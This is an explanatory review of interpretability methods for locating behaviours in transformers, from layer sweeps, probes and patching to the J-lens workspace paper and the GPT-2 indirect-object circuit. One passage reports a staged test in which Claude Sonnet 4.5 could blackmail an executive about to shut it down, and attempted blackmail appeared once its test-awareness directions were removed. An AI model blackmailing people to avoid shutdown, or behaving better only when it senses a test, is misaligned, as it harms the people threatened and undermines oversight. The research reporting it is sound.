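# Locating a behaviour in a network's layers, and how this relates to circuit analysis

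## What can be located in a transformer, and by what tests

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a score for every word or piece of a word that could come next. Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers, about a dozen in small models and around a hundred in large ones. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how such networks compute their outputs, often make localisation claims. A localisation claim ties a behaviour, such as recalling which city a landmark stands in, to a named part of the network. Some claims are about a range of layers, others are about a circuit, meaning a set of smaller parts and the connections between them, and a few are about single neurons. Researchers can make all of these claims about the same behaviour. The claims may then conflict or may describe one mechanism at different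 levels of detail, depending on what the named parts are and what the tests behind each claim can show.

### One token through the network

A transformer given the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" first splits it into tokens, the units of text that it processes. A token need not be a whole word. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool that teaches these methods to non-experts, notes that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers with thousands of entries in a current model. The residual stream at the token's position starts as this vector, and every layer adds its output to it.

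A layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. With x(l) for the stream as it enters layer l, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update as

x(l+1) = x(l) + attention(x(l)) + MLP(x(l) + attention(x(l)))

or, for short, x(l+1) = x(l) + attention + MLP. Like most such analyses, the formula leaves out normalisation, a rescaling step that modern models apply before each part.

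Each layer adds to the vector it receives rather than replacing it, so the residual stream at any depth equals the token's original vector plus everything earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) built their analysis on this view in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treating the stream as a communication channel. In their terms, a layer "reads" by multiplying the stream by a matrix that picks out certain directions, and "writes" by adding a vector back. Whatever layer 3 writes is still there for layer 20 to read, unless a layer in between adds its negative. They saw hints that some neurons and attention heads erase information this way, perhaps because the stream has limited room. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to 1.

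It is hard to assign a behaviour to a single layer because the layer that computes a piece of information can be far from the layer that uses it, and the residual stream carries the information through every layer between them.

The attention part has several heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head computes weights over only that position and earlier ones, takes a weighted sum of what it reads there, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. In the Colosseum prompt, the prediction comes from the last token, "of", so one or more heads must move information there from the landmark's name.

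The MLP multiplies the stream at one position by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The nonlinear function's outputs are the activations of the MLP's neurons, though "activation" is also the general word for any internal value that the model computes on a given input. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) rewrites the MLP's output as a sum over neurons, where each neuron's activation multiplies its own fixed output vector. A single neuron therefore also writes to the stream, always along the same line and with a strength that varies with the input.

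After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an unembedding matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, each logit is also a sum, with one term for each head, each MLP and the original token vector. A researcher can read off how much a given head added to the logit for "Rome". This term includes only the head's direct contribution, not the effect it had by changing the input of later layers.

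### Units, circuits and behaviours

Localisation claims use units of four sizes. The counts below are for GPT-2 small, an old model that much of the circuit literature studies.

| Unit | What it is | Number in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | One repeated block, attention part and MLP together; its depth is its position in the stack | 12 |
| Component | A part of a layer that a researcher can change separately, most often an attention head or a whole MLP | 144 heads and 12 MLPs |
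| Neuron | One hidden unit of an MLP, and so the smallest component | 36,864 |
| Feature | A direction in activation space that stands for a concept | Depends on the method that finds it |

The architecture defines layers, heads and neurons, but researchers have to find features. They look for features because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a model encodes more features than it has dimensions. The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. A transcoder also uses sparse features, but it learns to approximate an MLP's computation by predicting the MLP's output from its input.

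In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that a feature must match a concept, and that changing the feature must change the behaviour that goes with that concept. They add that a direction that controls refusal, the tendency to turn down a request, is not necessarily the only way the model represents refusal.

Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation, where the nodes are components or features and the edges are the routes by which one node's output reaches another. By this definition, a list of units without the edges between them is not a circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a working definition of a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on the task.

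*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an invented example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer responds to the combination and raises the score of "Prize". Locating the behaviour in the second layer is defensible, since the score changes there, but it omits the attention head, which is half of the mechanism.

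To test any such claim, researchers turn the behaviour into a set of prompts and a number to measure. In indirect object identification, a much-studied behaviour, the model should continue sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". The number is usually the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer, "Mary", minus that of a competing one, "John". So a paper's finding about where a model "recalls facts" is about the prompts and measure used in that paper. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the results are not evidence about prompts outside the set.

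### Tests that read activations

Reading tests examine a model's activations without changing its computation. They can show that information is present at some point in the network. Researchers often repeat a test at every layer to get a curve of the result against depth, called a layer sweep.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the activations at one layer. If a linear probe predicts well on new examples, the property is present at that layer in an easily readable form. Barez and colleagues warn that this result can mislead, because the probe may detect something that merely correlates with the property, or may be flexible enough to find patterns in noise, and later layers may never use the information. One safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and report how much better it does on the real ones.

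In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard, to Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an open model with 28 layers. The model's written answers caught 65 of the hazards, or 45%. Linear probes on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, meaning that a random hazardous case outscored a random harmless one 98.2% of the time. The paper subtracts 45% from 98.2% and reports a 53-point gap between knowledge and action, but the subtraction has no clear meaning because the two figures measure different things.

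The make-up of the cases probably helped the probes too. Physicians wrote half of the cases, and that half contains 132 of the 144 hazards. The other half consists of real patient messages. A classifier that detected only which half a case came from would reach an AUROC of about 83%. The probes did much better than that, so the activations very likely held hazard information that the answers did not reflect. However, the probes do not show where that information was, because every layer scored at least 95.4%.

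The logit lens needs no training. It applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if the model stopped there, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. When Lincroft and colleagues applied it to a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the layer-20 state at "Tower" ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. But the unembedding matrix fits the last layer's vectors, and earlier layers may hold information in another format, so a concept's absence from the top tokens is only weak evidence that the layer doesn't encode it. In the hospital-style cases of Basu and colleagues, words such as "emergency" and "ambulance" ranked thousands of places down on average at every layer, even though probes on the same model easily detected the hazards.

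Similarity measures compare whole sets of activations instead of looking for one property. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how far inputs that are close together in one set of activations are also close together in another. Barez and colleagues discuss using it to compare models, but the same calculation can compare two layers of one model. Neighbouring layers should be highly similar because each layer adds something to its input and passes on the result, but a researcher cannot tell from this similarity what either layer computes.

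### Tests that change activations

The other family of tests changes the computation and measures the effect on the output. In ablation, the bluntest of these tests, the researcher sets a component's output to zero, or replaces it with its average over many inputs, and checks how much of the behaviour is lost. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside the network. Either way, ablation removes everything the component contributes, so a head whose removal ruins the Colosseum prompt might handle landmarks specifically or English in general.

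Activation patching narrows down where a behaviour is located by replacing an activation with its value from another, matched run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the standard procedure. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the activations. They then run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and run that prompt again with one activation replaced by its stored clean value. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The result does not show whether it also carries information the prompts share, such as their language or the fact that both ask for a place. The choice of the second prompt therefore determines what the experiment can find. If the second prompt were an Italian version of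 the first, patching would trace the language instead of the landmark.

To compare patches, Zhang and Nanda put the result on a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the clean run:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is a logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome". Suppose the clean run gives 4, the corrupted run −2 and the patched run 2.5. The patch moves the output by 4.5 of the 6 points between the corrupted and clean runs, so recovery is 4.5/6, or 75%. Recovery can fall below 0% or exceed 100%, for instance when a component pushes the output away from the right answer.

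The measured recovery depends on the metric. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only candidates, the same three runs would give "Paris" probabilities of about 98%, 12% and 92%, and recovery would be 93% by probability instead of 75% by logit difference. By accuracy, the patch would count as a complete success, while one that reached a logit difference of −0.5, a quarter of the way, would count as no recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference the most because components add to it in a roughly linear way, so partial contributions stay visible. They also point out that a patch that only damages the model pulls the logits of both answers together. In the example above, that alone would raise the logit difference from −2 to 0 and register as 33% recovery, so it helps to check the two logits separately.

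Steering adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs. A common choice is the average activation on prompts that show the behaviour minus the average on prompts that do not, multiplied by a chosen strength. A shift in the output shows that changing the stream at that layer can change the behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the model ordinarily uses that vector, especially at high strengths, and it needs to be compared with the effect of a random vector. Basu and colleagues steered their model at layer 23, where the probe had done best. At strength 1, their vector corrected 5 of 79 missed hazards and disrupted 5 of 65 correct detections, while a random vector of the same strength corrected 7 of the missed hazards. At strength 10, their vector corrected 19 and disrupted 4.

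### Needed and enough

Patching a clean activation into a corrupted run, called denoising, tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Patching a corrupted activation into a clean run, called noising, tests whether the behaviour needs the activation that was replaced. Ablation also tests for need, but it replaces the activation with zero or an average.

Noising and denoising can pick out different components. In the "Nobel Peace Prize" example, noising shows that the behaviour depends on both the head and the neuron. Denoising picks out only the neuron, because restoring the head's output doesn't help while the token "Peace" is still corrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an AND gate. With an OR gate, either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, so restoring either one brings it back, but corrupting only one changes nothing because the other still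 works. A researcher who used only noising would conclude that neither component mattered.

"Enough" has a stricter sense for whole circuits. When a researcher denoises one component, all later parts of the network can respond to the restored value and contribute to the answer. To test a circuit, the researcher instead holds everything outside it at corrupted values, so that only the circuit's own parts and connections can produce the answer. The circuit's faithfulness is how well it then reproduces the full model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely small, needed and enough all at once, and that they typically account for 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour.

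### Patching the stream or patching a component

"Patching layer 20" can refer to two quite different experiments. In one, the researcher overwrites the whole residual stream at that depth, usually at a single token position. The stream is the sum of everything written to it so far, so the patch includes the work of all the layers below. Lincroft and colleagues moved the layer-20 state at "Tower" from their Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum prompt at the same layer, and the answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". By layer 20, then, that position held enough information to determine the answer, though a much earlier layer may have put it there. If the researcher overwrote the stream at every position, recovery would be 100% at any depth, because all the layers above would repeat the clean run.

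In the other experiment, the researcher overwrites only what one head or one MLP adds to the stream. If the layer 5 MLP is the only MLP that writes the landmark's city into the stream, a stream patch at that position will restore the answer when applied after layer 5 or any later layer, until attention heads have copied the information elsewhere. Among patches of single MLP outputs, only the one at layer 5 will restore the answer.

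Component patches come closer to identifying the part responsible for a behaviour, but they have a milder form of the same problem. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a component's stored output comes from a run in which everything before it was clean. Patching a late head alone can therefore restore the behaviour even if that head only passes on an earlier layer's result. Researchers use path patching to find which earlier component the head depends on. This method changes only what one component receives from another and leaves every other path unchanged.

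## The case for layers: behaviours occupy bands of depth

Path patching starts from a list of candidate components, and a large model has thousands of attention heads. Researchers often study whole layers first because there are far fewer of them. Some also argue that depth is a real level of organisation in trained transformers. They propose that different models process text in roughly the same order, with early layers assembling words from tokens, middle layers working with meanings, and the last layers determining the output token. These bands of layers have blurred edges, and the account does not specify which heads and neurons do the work within each one.

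Early evidence for bands of depth came from BERT, a 2018 Google model that predicts missing words from the text on both sides. In 2019 Tenney, Das and Pavlick trained probes on its layers. From the lower layers to the higher ones, parts of speech became readable first, then sentence structure, then the roles that people and things play in an event, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. Older language software ran its steps in much the same order. But a probe can't show that a model uses what the probe detects, so later researchers tested the role of depth by removing layers and changing their order.

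### Deleting and swapping layers

Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a researcher can skip one and the next layer will still receive a vector of the right size. Researchers ran this test on image networks in 2016, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) applied it to transformers. Skipping the first layer did serious damage, but skipping any other layer barely raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

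In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran a larger version of the experiment on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They deleted one layer or swapped it with its neighbour, without retraining, and the altered model's top next token matched the original's 72 to 95% of the time. That range can't include the first layer, because deleting or moving it left every model with predictions spread thinly over many tokens. Lad and colleagues think the first layer extends the embedding, the table that turns tokens into vectors, so without it the later layers get almost no information about the current token. Swapping the last two layers was about as harmful in some models, though the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. In the middle, swapping did less harm than deleting, so some of what neighbouring layers do there apparently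 doesn't depend on their order.

The mild effect in the middle makes it harder to attribute a behaviour to any one layer. But the contrast between the middle and the ends supports the layer view, and it appeared in every model and on three standard benchmarks.

To find out what changes with depth, Lad and colleagues compared layers using centered kernel alignment (CKA) and found blocks of similar layers, with similarity dropping between blocks. They then proposed four stages, based on earlier findings and several measurements of 16 models from five families.

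| Stage | Proposed work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation, in the first layers | Joins tokens into words and names | Heads attend mostly to nearby tokens, and losing the first layer is catastrophic |
| Feature engineering, up to about the midpoint | Builds up features of meaning | A probe for word sense does best in the middle, while the logit lens shows no confident prediction yet |
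| Prediction ensembling, from about the midpoint | Turns features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear, and are densest at about 85% of depth |
| Residual sharpening, in the last layers | Rules out unlikely tokens | Neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber those that promote them, and MLP outputs grow |

The word-sense probe classified whether "bank" meant the same thing in two sentences. Across model families, its accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. The logit lens result is weaker support for the second stage, because the lens is less reliable at these depths and may itself cause some of the uncertainty.

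Lad and colleagues call the boundaries approximate. They allow for several stages within one layer and note that individual tokens may follow different paths from the average. In the peer-reviewed version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, they kept the accuracy figures and the four stages but renamed the last one "residual calibration". They also ended the abstract with a "hypothesis" about depth, where they had offered a "framework" in the preprint's abstract.

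### Removing many layers at once

If a model can lose one middle layer, it may be able to lose several. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, tested this on seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. To choose a block of n layers to remove, they measured how far the stream at the last token turns between the block's input and its output:

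d = (1/π) × arccos(cosine similarity of x(l) and x(l+n))

The distance d is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. A small value means the block barely changes the stream's direction, so the layer after it should still work on the block's input. Gromov and colleagues removed the block with the smallest distance and then "healed" the model with a short round of fine-tuning. The blocks that were easiest to remove were usually deep ones, but the last layer had to stay.

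As Gromov and colleagues removed more layers, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed nearly flat and then dropped abruptly to chance. The drop came after removing 45 to 55% of layers from the Llama-2 models, 35% from Mistral 7B, 25% from Phi-2 and about 20% from the Qwen models. Fine-tuning made only a modest difference to these scores, so the models hadn't just relearned the answers. Removing any layers hurt performance on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. Gromov and colleagues concluded that shallow layers probably store and retrieve knowledge, while deeper ones matter for computations such as mathematical reasoning.

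Later studies support part of this division. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) sums up earlier work in which models kept over 80% of their accuracy on classification tests after losing 20 to 25% of their layers. This did not carry over consistently to tasks such as GSM8K, where a model must write out several steps. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that shallow layers mattered most for predicting text and retrieving information, and middle-to-deep layers for reasoning and generation. But the pattern varied strongly with the model and the metric.

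Which layers look dispensable depends partly on the metric. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) compared seven ways of searching for removable layers in three model families. When the goal was to preserve perplexity, the removable layers formed an unbroken run in the middle-to-late part of the network. When the goal was to preserve the model's preference for right answers on common-sense questions, they were more scattered.

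Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) tried to separate recall from reasoning more directly in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, but their study is too small to settle much. When they disabled parts of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that they had linked to recall, recall accuracy fell by 15% and reasoning accuracy by 2%. Disabling the parts they had linked to reasoning had roughly the opposite effect. But they used only 30 questions of each kind, so 15% is four or five questions. They also conclude that reasoning depends on deeper layers, but the layers they list as consistently specialised for reasoning are 1, 2 and 18, out of 28.

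### A shared format in the middle layers

The multilingual studies make a more specific claim, that models represent the same meaning in much the same way in their middle layers, whatever its language or format. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, ran 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences through four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At each layer, they measured how similar the two sentences' streams were at the last token, then subtracted the average similarity of unrelated pairs. The remaining similarity was greatest in the middle layers.

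Wu and colleagues also gave 1,000 Chinese passages from Wikipedia to Llama-3, whose training text was mostly English. After layer 17, and until layer 31 of 32, the logit lens gave the English translation of the next token a higher probability than the Chinese token. The effect isn't specific to English, although researchers often describe it as the model "thinking in English". Baichuan-2, a mainly Chinese model, favoured Chinese in its middle layers when it processed English text. BLOOM, which had a more balanced training mix, didn't clearly favour either language, although sentences and their translations still had similar streams in its middle layers.

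Similar tests on arithmetic, computer code, images and sounds also found a shared format. For sentences paired with formal descriptions of their meaning, Wu and colleagues ruled out the simplest explanation, that the two contain the same words. They swapped two names in each description, which changed its meaning but not its words. In most models the correct description was still closer to the sentence than the altered one was, though BLOOM did little better than chance.

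They then changed the stream to test whether the models use this format. A steering vector made from the English words "Good" and "Bad" shifted the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text about as well as one made from Spanish or Chinese words. In 846 sums such as "4=1+3", they added a vector for "two" minus "three" just before the last number. At the best strength, more than 90% of the time the models wrote "2" and then added "+1" to keep the sum true. This is good evidence that digits and English number words share a format, but poor evidence that they share it in the middle layers, because the change was at layer 25 of 32 in Llama-3 and layer 30 of 32 in Llama-2.

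Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used patching to find the depths at which language and meaning enter the stream during translation. They took a prompt that asks Llama 2 7B to translate "book" from German to Italian, and patched its stream at the last token into a prompt that asks for "lemon" to go from French to Chinese. Over 200 such pairs of prompts, the outcome depended on the layer:

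- Up to layer 11, the patch had little effect, and the model gave the Chinese for "lemon".
- From layer 12 to about layer 16, it gave the Italian for "lemon".
- From there on, it gave the Italian for "book".

The output language is therefore settled in an earlier layer than the word's meaning, at least at the last position. As with any patch of the whole stream, an earlier layer at another position may have computed the information. Dumas and colleagues next averaged a concept's stream vectors over several languages and patched in the average. If each language had its own version of the concept, the average should have been a useless blend, but it improved the model's translations. They saw the same pattern in six other models. They also cite a parallel study of factual recall in which content and language entered the stream in the opposite order, so the order seems to depend on the task.

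Training only some of a model's layers is another way to test the outer bands. Salim, Ku and Pao did this in *Positional Cognitive Specialization* (peer-reviewed, AAAI 2026), teaching Llama 2 7B Javanese and Sundanese. For translation into the new language, training the last 10 layers gave high accuracy and training the first 10 gave no gain. For translation out of it, the early layers mattered instead. Training only the four layers at each end came within 2 to 3% of training the whole model, and the results got worse as the trained layers moved towards the middle. Training the early layers also included the embedding, and training the late ones included the unembedding, so the comparison isn't purely between layers. Still, the results fit the idea that the middle layers already hold meanings that a new language can use.

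The claim that a model represents meaning in a form shared across languages is separate from the claim that it does so in its middle layers. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found a small set of neurons whose removal badly damages performance in every language. It also found that neurons shared between languages became more common and more important as models developed. These findings support a common core but don't show at what depth it sits.

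### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, often called the workspace paper. The name comes from a neuroscience theory in which a small amount of information becomes available to many brain processes at once. The researchers looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. They used a new tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, to estimate which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text.

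A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it gives the change in each number of the final stream that would follow a tiny change in each number of the stream at layer l. The researchers compute

J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

where h(l, t) is the stream at layer l and position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. They average over positions and over 1,000 prompts, which leaves one matrix for each layer. The averaging removes effects peculiar to a single prompt. To read a vector h, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps, with W as the unembedding matrix:

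lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J(l) × h))

The result is a ranked list of tokens. If J(l) is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens. The J-lens estimates how the later layers transform the vector instead of assuming, as the logit lens does, that early and late layers use the same format.

The lens also assigns each token a direction in the stream at each layer, and researchers can edit the stream along these directions. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and "spider" appears in the lens at middle layers. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for "ant", the answer became "6". Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the middle step took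 effect about 17% earlier in the stack than swapping the answer itself, as expected if the model works out the animal before the number of legs.

### How Anthropic found the middle band

The workspace paper numbers depth from 0 to 100, whatever the number of layers. The researchers first used CKA to compare the J-lens directions of different layers, and found an early block, a long middle block and a short late one. They then followed four measurements through the stack:

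- how often the lens's top tokens include the model's actual next token;
- how sharply the lens's scores peak on a few tokens;
- how long the same top token persists from one position to the next;
- how many dimensions the lens directions span.

All four change around depth 38, where the lens begins to show clear and lasting content. Around depth 92, its readouts become predictions of the next token. The researchers call the band between these depths the workspace.

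All these measurements depend on the J-lens, so the early layers may look empty only because the lens fails there. In a check that didn't use the lens, the researchers blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions and placed the blend in ordinary sentences. In the early layers, the stream changed smoothly with the proportions. From about depth 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. This is evidence that something changes at that depth, at least for country names, but it doesn't rule out earlier content that the lens misses.

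### What removing the representations harmed and spared

Anthropic's researchers tested what the band's contents are for by removing the ten most active J-lens directions at every position, over a range of layers that depended on the strength of the test. They kept the directions for tokens that the intact model was already likely to output next, to disrupt reasoning more than the ability to name an answer. At the strongest setting, accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell almost to zero.

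The workspace paper tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks. The model scored at or near its normal level on MMLU, judging sentiment and grammar, picking the odd one out and finding answers in a passage. It dropped well below the intact Haiku 4.5 on analogies, summaries, translation, trivia questions, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets. Its performance on maths problems fell much less when it could write out its steps. When asked to describe its experience, the model remained fluent, but its language became more detached and mechanical.

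The ablation's effects don't divide neatly into harmed reasoning and spared routine tasks. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary, lists recalling simple facts as something that doesn't involve these representations, yet trivia questions were among the tasks that suffered. MMLU scores held up both under this ablation and when Gromov and colleagues removed many deep layers, so multiple-choice tests may just be easy for a damaged model to pass.

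The ablation also does not show what the middle layers do as a whole. The J-lens directions account for less than a tenth of the variation in the stream at those layers, and the layers still run without them. In one experiment, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" along these directions while the model processed a Spanish passage. When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The language was evidently also available to the model in some other form.

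### Attempts to repeat the result

Claude's weights aren't public, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on the same models. Anthropic released code for the method along with the paper and several invited commentaries, and the website Neuronpedia shows J-lens readouts for open models. These let people check whether the lens produces sensible words, but they don't test the swaps or ablations.

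A self-described beginner reported that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens on two open models, GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). On 60 prompts, the J-lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. It was also worse at predicting tokens up to five places ahead. The first fit used only 30 text sequences, compared with the 1,000 prompts Anthropic used, but a second fit with 150 gave nearly the same result.

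The next-token comparison is a poor test of Anthropic's claim, because the J-lens is meant to show concepts that the model isn't about to output, and even in Claude it predicts the next token badly before the last few layers. The result for later tokens is stronger evidence against the claim. But the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and the attempt did not include looking for a middle band, swapping concepts or removing directions. It gives good reason to doubt that the J-lens improves on the logit lens in small models, but it leaves the claim about a workspace in large models untested.

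### What a band can be used for

Layer sweeps are popular partly because they take little compute. At one token position, sweeping the residual stream takes one patch per layer, while testing every neuron takes tens of thousands of patches, even in GPT-2 small. Researchers can also sweep a large model whose circuits nobody has traced, as they did with causal tracing, a patching method for factual recall. A sweep also suggests where to attach a monitor or add a steering vector.

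The workspace paper gives an example of both uses. In a staged test, Sonnet 4.5 had the chance to blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. The J-lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still processing the prompt. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words from the workspace layers, the share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs. None of this required knowing which heads or neurons had detected that the scenario was staged.

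To study how such content travels between token positions, the researchers had to look inside the layers, at individual attention heads. They picked the 1% of heads in the band that best copy J-lens directions from one position to another. When they switched those heads off, the model could name a concept they had planted in its activations 9% of the time, down from 54%. Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers caused no such drop.

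## The case for circuits: behaviours are computed by connected components

The random heads in that last comparison sat in the same layers as the heads that carried the planted concept, so depth can't explain why only one group mattered. The case for circuits starts from results like this. A layer of GPT-2 small contains 12 attention heads and 3,072 neurons, and many of them do work unrelated to the behaviour being studied. Most behaviours also take several steps, and a step that uses the output of an earlier one has to come later in the network, so one computation can span many layers. Locating a behaviour "in layers 7 and 8" therefore includes unrelated parts of those layers and leaves out the earlier parts that supplied their input. To explain the behaviour, a researcher has to identify the parts involved and trace what each one receives from the others.

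### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

The best-known attempt is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects. For example, the model predicts "Mary" as the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The study filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference between the two names was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right one.

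A simple rule solves the task: list the names, cross out any that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues concluded that 26 of the model's 144 heads carry out something close to this rule. They found these heads by using path patching to work backwards from the output.

The method needs a second sentence that keeps the template but removes the clue. They used three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to", where no name occurs twice and so no answer is right. To measure how much one head (the sender) directly affects another part of the model (the receiver), they followed these steps:

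1. Run the model on both sentences and store every head's output.
2. Run the original sentence again, with the sender's output taken from the three-name sentence and every other head held at its original output. Record what now arrives at the receiver.
3. Run the original sentence once more, give the receiver the recorded input, let everything after it respond as usual, and measure the change in the logit difference.

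Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks any route through a third head, although effects can still pass through MLPs.

With the final residual stream as the receiver, only a few heads had a large effect, all in the last three layers. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 raise the score of the right name. (The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from 0.) On average, these "name mover" heads give "Mary" 59% of their attention. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues fed them the stream from a name's position and looked at which tokens their output favoured. The name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the score of the name they attend to. These "negative name movers" may stop the model from being too confident.

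The name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John" because of information from earlier heads. An attention head sets its weights by comparing a query, computed at the current position, with a key at each position it can read from. It then copies a third vector, the value, from the positions that match best. Path patching into the name movers' queries identified four heads in layers 7 and 8. They act at the last word, "to", and attend mostly to the second "John". Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads because they reduce the name movers' attention to the subject of the sentence.

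The S-inhibition heads pass on two pieces of information: which name occurs twice, and where it first occurred. To separate them, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Let P be 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it points to the other name. Let T be 1 if the name itself is correct, 0 if it is an unrelated name and −1 if it is the other name. The results roughly followed

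logit difference ≈ 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

Position therefore matters more than twice as much as identity. Reversing the position information alone made the model prefer "John", with a measured logit difference of −0.99.

The position information comes from heads that act at the second "John". Duplicate token heads attend from there to the first "John", and induction heads attend to the word after it, "went". In other settings, induction heads continue repeated patterns. If "B" followed "A" earlier in the text and "A" appears again, they raise the score of "B". They find the right place using previous token heads, which record, at each position, the preceding word. In this circuit, the induction heads' output mainly marks a position. When Wang and colleagues altered the position information in the output of the duplicate token and induction heads, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as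 much as it did when they altered the S-inhibition heads directly. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect.

This account is far more informative than a list of important heads because it includes separate, testable claims about what each group of heads reads, what it writes and which later heads use the result.

### How well the circuit holds up

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with that head's average output over three-name sentences from the same template. The averages keep information about the grammar and about the need for a name to come next, so the circuit only has to account for the choice between the two names.

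They proposed three criteria. Writing F for the average logit difference, M for the full model, C for the circuit and K for a set of heads to remove, they asked for

- faithfulness: F(C) should be close to F(M);
- completeness: for every K within the circuit, F(C without K) should be close to F(M without K);
- minimality: for every head in the circuit, there should be some K such that removing the head as well as K makes a clear difference.

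The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, so the researchers credit it with 87% of the model's performance. A smaller version with 13 heads came within 0.1, so it would have seemed better on faithfulness alone. But it did worse when the researchers removed whole classes of heads, partly because it lacked eight backup heads, which take over when the name movers are missing.

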